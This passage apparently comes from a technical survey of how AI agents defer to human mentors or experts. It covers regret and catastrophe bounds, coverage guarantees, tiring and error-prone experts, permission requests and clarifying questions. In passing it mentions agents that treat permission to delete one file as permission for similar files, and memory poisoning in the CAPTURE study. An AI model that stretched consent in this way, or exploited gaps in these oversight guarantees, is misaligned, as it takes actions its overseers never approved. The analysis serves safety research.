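The period a guarantee covers matters most when errors are irreversible. If a robot's set of options includes the right one 99% of the time, it will omit the right one in about ten of 1,000 tasks. A catastrophe guarantee instead covers all 1,000 tasks together. With a regret of 0.01, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe at any point in the run is one percentage point higher than the mentor's. Consistency establishes neither the error rate per task nor the chance of catastrophe over the run, because even the best possible rule may often be wrong.

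Papers on consistency use "regret" in a different sense. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), conditional regret is the excess expected loss on a single input, and it doesn't build up over time.

Coverage is hard to extend to long tasks. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of including the right option, all 20 include it only 36% of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* concludes that better calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over the whole task. Yuan and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold as the agent learns, but coverage reaches the target only in the long run, and only if the agent's policy stabilizes.

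A designer also cannot simply demand the same coverage on every case. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that, with finite data, exact coverage for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions.

### The mentor bounds over a million steps

The table below evaluates the 2024 bounds of Plaut and colleagues for a run of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

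| Input dimensions | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 |

In ten dimensions, the bounds allow the agent to ask on 72% of steps and still be 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. A run would need 10^42 steps to bring these figures down to their one-dimensional values. In one dimension, the 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks fewer questions (about 32,000) but allows more regret (0.03). In ten dimensions, it asks 534,000 questions and allows a regret of 0.53.

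These are worst-case upper bounds. They cover every environment and mentor that meet the assumptions, including environments an adversary designed to mislead the agent. An agent that keeps receiving the same few kinds of request would soon have seen a case similar to most new ones, and might ask far less often than these bounds allow.

The simplified figures are also lower than the actual ceilings because they leave out a logarithmic factor, which is about 14 for a million steps. Including it, with all the other constants set to 1, raises the regret ceiling to 0.14 in one dimension and to about 7 in ten. Regret here is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a ceiling of 7 doesn't constrain it. The ceiling on questions rises to at least 1.4 million even in one dimension, which is more than the number of steps. The theorem shows that regret and the rate of asking eventually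 fall, but it doesn't give a useful estimate for a run of this length.

The number of dimensions matters because the agent needs earlier cases near each new one. In one dimension, the algorithm acts alone only if it has a suitable earlier case within 0.0001 of the new input, and about 10,000 cases are enough to cover the interval from 0 to 1. In ten dimensions, it accepts a case up to 0.27 away, which allows worse mistakes, but covering a cube with sides of length 1 still takes about 518,000 cases. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier regret bound, for environments where every mistake is recoverable, has the same exponent as theirs. This suggests that the slow progress comes from the number of dimensions rather than irreversibility.

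Learned representations might reduce the problem. A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but a trained network may map photographs of familiar scenes close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The agent would then need earlier cases only along that surface, so the same counting argument should give a smaller upper bound, although the theorems use the full number of dimensions. The smoothness condition could still hold, because the 2025 version compares the inputs with any fixed baseline distribution, including one that lies on the surface.

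Discarding dimensions helps only if new inputs stay near the lower-dimensional surface and the representation keeps everything that affects safety. In CoinRun, the agent's representation appeared to leave out the coin. Two situations that differed only in the coin's position would then be at distance zero, and local generalization would require the mentor's action in one to be just as good in the other. Discarding dimensions therefore lowers the bound but can violate the local generalization assumption that the bound depends on.

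Plaut and colleagues suggest another remedy: giving the agent a set of recorded cases before it starts, so that it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

### Adding the mentor's own risk

In the 2024 model, regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Rearranging this gives

agent's chance of catastrophe = mentor's chance of catastrophe + regret.

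If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time and the regret is 1%, the agent would cause one about 11% of the time. Adding the two figures is only approximate because the 2025 paper defines regret as the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. Under that definition, a regret of 0.01 gives about 10.9%.

Reducing regret further would barely lower the agent's risk in this example. Cutting regret from 1% to 0.1% lowers the agent's risk from 11% to 10.1%, while halving the mentor's risk lowers the agent's to 6%. When the mentor is the main source of risk, training reviewers or giving them safer options is likely to be more useful than a better learning algorithm.

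Both probabilities cover the whole run, so the mentor's risk per step must be very small. A 10% risk over a million steps is only about one in ten million per step. A mentor with a risk of one in 10,000 per step would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a million steps. Any agent would then have almost no regret, because it could hardly do worse than the mentor.

Longer runs don't solve this. In one dimension, the simplified bound reaches 0.001 only for a run of a billion steps. Over that many steps, even the mentor with a risk of one in ten million per step would almost certainly fail.

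### Which assumptions practical systems meet

| Assumption | Deferral classifiers | Online deferral | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, competent mentor | Partly: the system learns how accurate the experts were in training | Partly: some methods allow errors or change, but KL-PBD requires perfect experts | No: users differ, tire and approve by habit |
| Detectable novelty | No: training assumes that new cases resemble old ones | No: the methods rely on stable patterns instead | No: agents are often confident when wrong |
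| Known, learnable policy class | Partly: the designer picks a class, which may not contain the best rule | Mostly: methods compete with simple rules or assume simple models | No: nobody has identified a suitable class |
| Stable goals | Usually: each case has a right answer | Usually: the standard for a right answer stays fixed | No: tasks vary and users change their minds |
| Help as a demonstrated action | Yes: the expert's answer becomes the output | Yes, although one method corrects the answer first | Only when a person takes over |

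A fixed mentor always takes the same action on the same input. Two radiologists may disagree about a scan, and one radiologist may judge it differently at different times of day, so there may be no single policy for the agent to learn. A designer could add the radiologist's identity and the time of day to the input, but each adds a dimension. In the table, going from one dimension to two raises the upper limit on questions from 100,000 to 251,000.

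Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector's score could replace the distance between inputs as the measure of novelty. However, existing detectors make errors, and the proof does not account for them. In one dimension with L = 1, the distance check limits the harm from any single mistake to 0.0001. If a detector wrongly treats a trap as familiar, a single mistake can cause the maximum harm of 1, which is 10,000 times that limit. Even a detector that is almost always right could therefore fail to protect the agent.

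Language also poses a difficulty because instructions with nearly the same words can call for different actions, as in "Delete the draft after sending it" and "Delete the draft instead of sending it". A representation that put these two instructions close together would violate local generalization.

The policy class must be both simple enough to learn and broad enough to contain the mentor's policy. The regret bound grows in proportion to the VC dimension, which can be enormous for a large neural network. With a VC dimension of one million and one-dimensional inputs, the simplified bound stays above 1 until the run reaches 10^18 steps.

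Online deferral methods can avoid this by measuring regret against a weaker benchmark. KL-PBD's benchmark, for example, uses only the same 21 confidence levels as the method, not the question itself. Saketos and colleagues note that with a continuous confidence score, using more levels would lose less information but require the method to learn more accuracies.

Deferral only makes sense if goals are somewhat stable. Dang and colleagues let an adversary choose the inputs but require the right answers to follow a fixed probability rule, because otherwise there would be no consistent standard for judging an expert. The 2024 mentor model lets payoffs change from step to step, but it limits those changes by requiring the mentor's policy to stay the same and local generalization to hold throughout. Neither model covers a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox on Monday but wants every message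 kept on Tuesday, unless the input records the change.

A machine that reads a few sensors and can hand control to a trained operator comes closest to meeting all five assumptions. A general-purpose assistant is much further from meeting them, even though it can ask questions more easily.

### Why a question about intent doesn't fit

In the mentor model, the right action depends only on what the agent can see, so each answer from the mentor helps with later cases. But the agent may not be able to see a user's intent. Dai and colleagues treat intent as a hidden part of the situation, because two users can send the same request and want different things.

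Suppose that every request has two equally likely readings, that the agent can't tell which one the user means without asking, and that knowing one user's intent doesn't help predict the next user's. If the agent asks about 100 of 1,000 requests, it will misread about 450 of the other 900. Because there is no pattern to learn, the agent must either keep asking about almost every request or keep making mistakes at a steady rate. The number of questions and the regret therefore can't both grow sublinearly when regret is measured against a mentor who knows what each user wants.

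A better standard is the best policy that also has to ask what the user means. If a misreading adds 10 to the loss, a question adds 1, and guesses at ambiguous requests are wrong half the time, that policy asks about every ambiguous request. Its loss is 1 per request, compared with an average of 5 for guessing. An agent could learn to match it by finding out which requests are ambiguous and which questions resolve them. It would still have to ask indefinitely, so learning to stop asking is the wrong goal here. The exception is a lasting preference, such as always wanting an aisle seat, which the agent needs to ask about only once.

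When a mentor answers, the mentor's action takes effect, so the only risk on that step comes from that action. After a user answers a clarifying question, however, the agent still has to choose an action, and it may misunderstand the answer or carry out the task badly.

A permission request seems closer to the mentor model because it concerns a specific action, but approval shows only that the person allows the action, not that they would have chosen it. A refusal doesn't show what to do instead. Permission also conflicts with local generalization, because an agent that reused consent the way it reuses a mentor's answers would treat permission to delete one file as permission to delete similar files.

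### Experts who tire

Recent work on deferral drops the assumption that an expert's accuracy stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in the CIFAR-10H data who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

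If an expert's accuracy on some type of case fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% later, a system with 77% confidence should defer at first and answer for itself after the drop. A rule that ignored time would be wrong in one of the two periods. Mou and colleagues show that the best rule still compares the expert with the classifier, but uses the expert's accuracy at that moment. They estimate that accuracy with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred.

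Mou and colleagues' method did better than standard deferral in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, which used simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time, but they don't prove a regret bound. Selective feedback also remains a problem, because the system gets no new evidence about a tired expert once it stops deferring to them. It can then predict their recovery after a break only if it learned such a pattern in training.

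The system's own deferrals can also tire the expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already sent. One simulated expert starts at 80% accuracy, rises to 95% and then declines towards 50%. Each deferral can therefore make later ones less useful, much as it lengthens the wait when experts have a queue. The best policy may be for the system to decide a moderately hard case itself and save the expert's attention for a harder one.

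Zhang and colleagues train the system by reinforcement learning to maximise accuracy while keeping the expert's workload within set limits. At equal deferral rates, it was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's performance is constant. The fatigue curves draw on psychological research, but the experts were simulated and could not recover during a session. This work has no regret bound either.

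Dang and colleagues prove a bound for experts whose accuracy changes. The input can include the time, and the bound compares the system with the best single linear rule. If the time of day is the only relevant input, a linear rule can't describe an expert who gets worse before lunch and recovers afterwards, so matching the best one may be of little value. The bound is also high. When the possible answers and experts total ten and the other quantities are set to 1, it allows an average regret of about 0.33 per case after a million cases.

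### Experts who make mistakes

An expert's mistakes do less harm if they are predictable, because a system can learn to correct them, as the method of Montreuil and colleagues does. An extension of their regret bound covers models that only approximate these errors, but it allows more regret and requires the designer to supply a limit on how inaccurate the models are.

The proof assumes that consulting an expert doesn't change the outcome. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, but an agent asks for permission so that the answer can change what happens next. An agent may also never find out whether an action it didn't take would have been harmful, so it can't always supply the outcomes that the method needs.

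Unpredictable mistakes are harder to learn from. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates agents that learn from an expert's data before acting. If the expert often chose at random among the wrong actions, the data in the worst case did not help the agent. An adversarial expert made choices that would have been best in a different world. If this expert was rarely right, the agent came to believe that it was in that other world, and could end up with more regret than if it had received no data.

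When mistakes can be irreversible, the theory still depends on safe mentors. A mentor may not have to recognise every danger, but they may have to take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor has created. For example, a driver careful enough never to enter a skid may not know how to get out of one. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe in such situations.

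### Theory for clarifying questions

Results on clarifying questions mostly concern a single decision, not learning over a long run. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies agents that must distinguish a real change in a user's preferences from malicious entries in the agent's memory. It proves that an agent allowed to ask can achieve results that an agent forced to decide immediately cannot. If the agent would be wrong 30% of the time without asking and the user's replies are wrong 10% of the time, combining the agent's own judgment with the replies makes it wrong at most 10% of the time.

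The theorem assumes that once the user's true preference is fixed, errors in the user's reply are unrelated to the evidence the agent already has. *CAPTURE* calls this assumption close to definitional because the paper defines the true preference partly by what the user confirms. The theorem therefore isn't evidence of how accurate real replies are.

Other work uses regret to describe or score clarification but does not prove bounds on regret. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's choice between acting and asking in terms of expected regret, which here means the expected loss from acting before knowing what the other person wants. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a language model finds useful questions, uses the replies and knows when to stop. Low regret on a benchmark's conversations does not guarantee low regret on others.

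*Conf-Gen* (2026) provides a coverage guarantee rather than a regret guarantee. A language model rates how ambiguous a question is, and a chatbot keeps asking for clarification until the rating passes a threshold. Calibrating the threshold on example conversations ensures that, with a chosen probability, the chatbot has asked enough before it answers. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the final answer is correct or limit needless questions. Raising the chosen probability makes the chatbot ask more questions.
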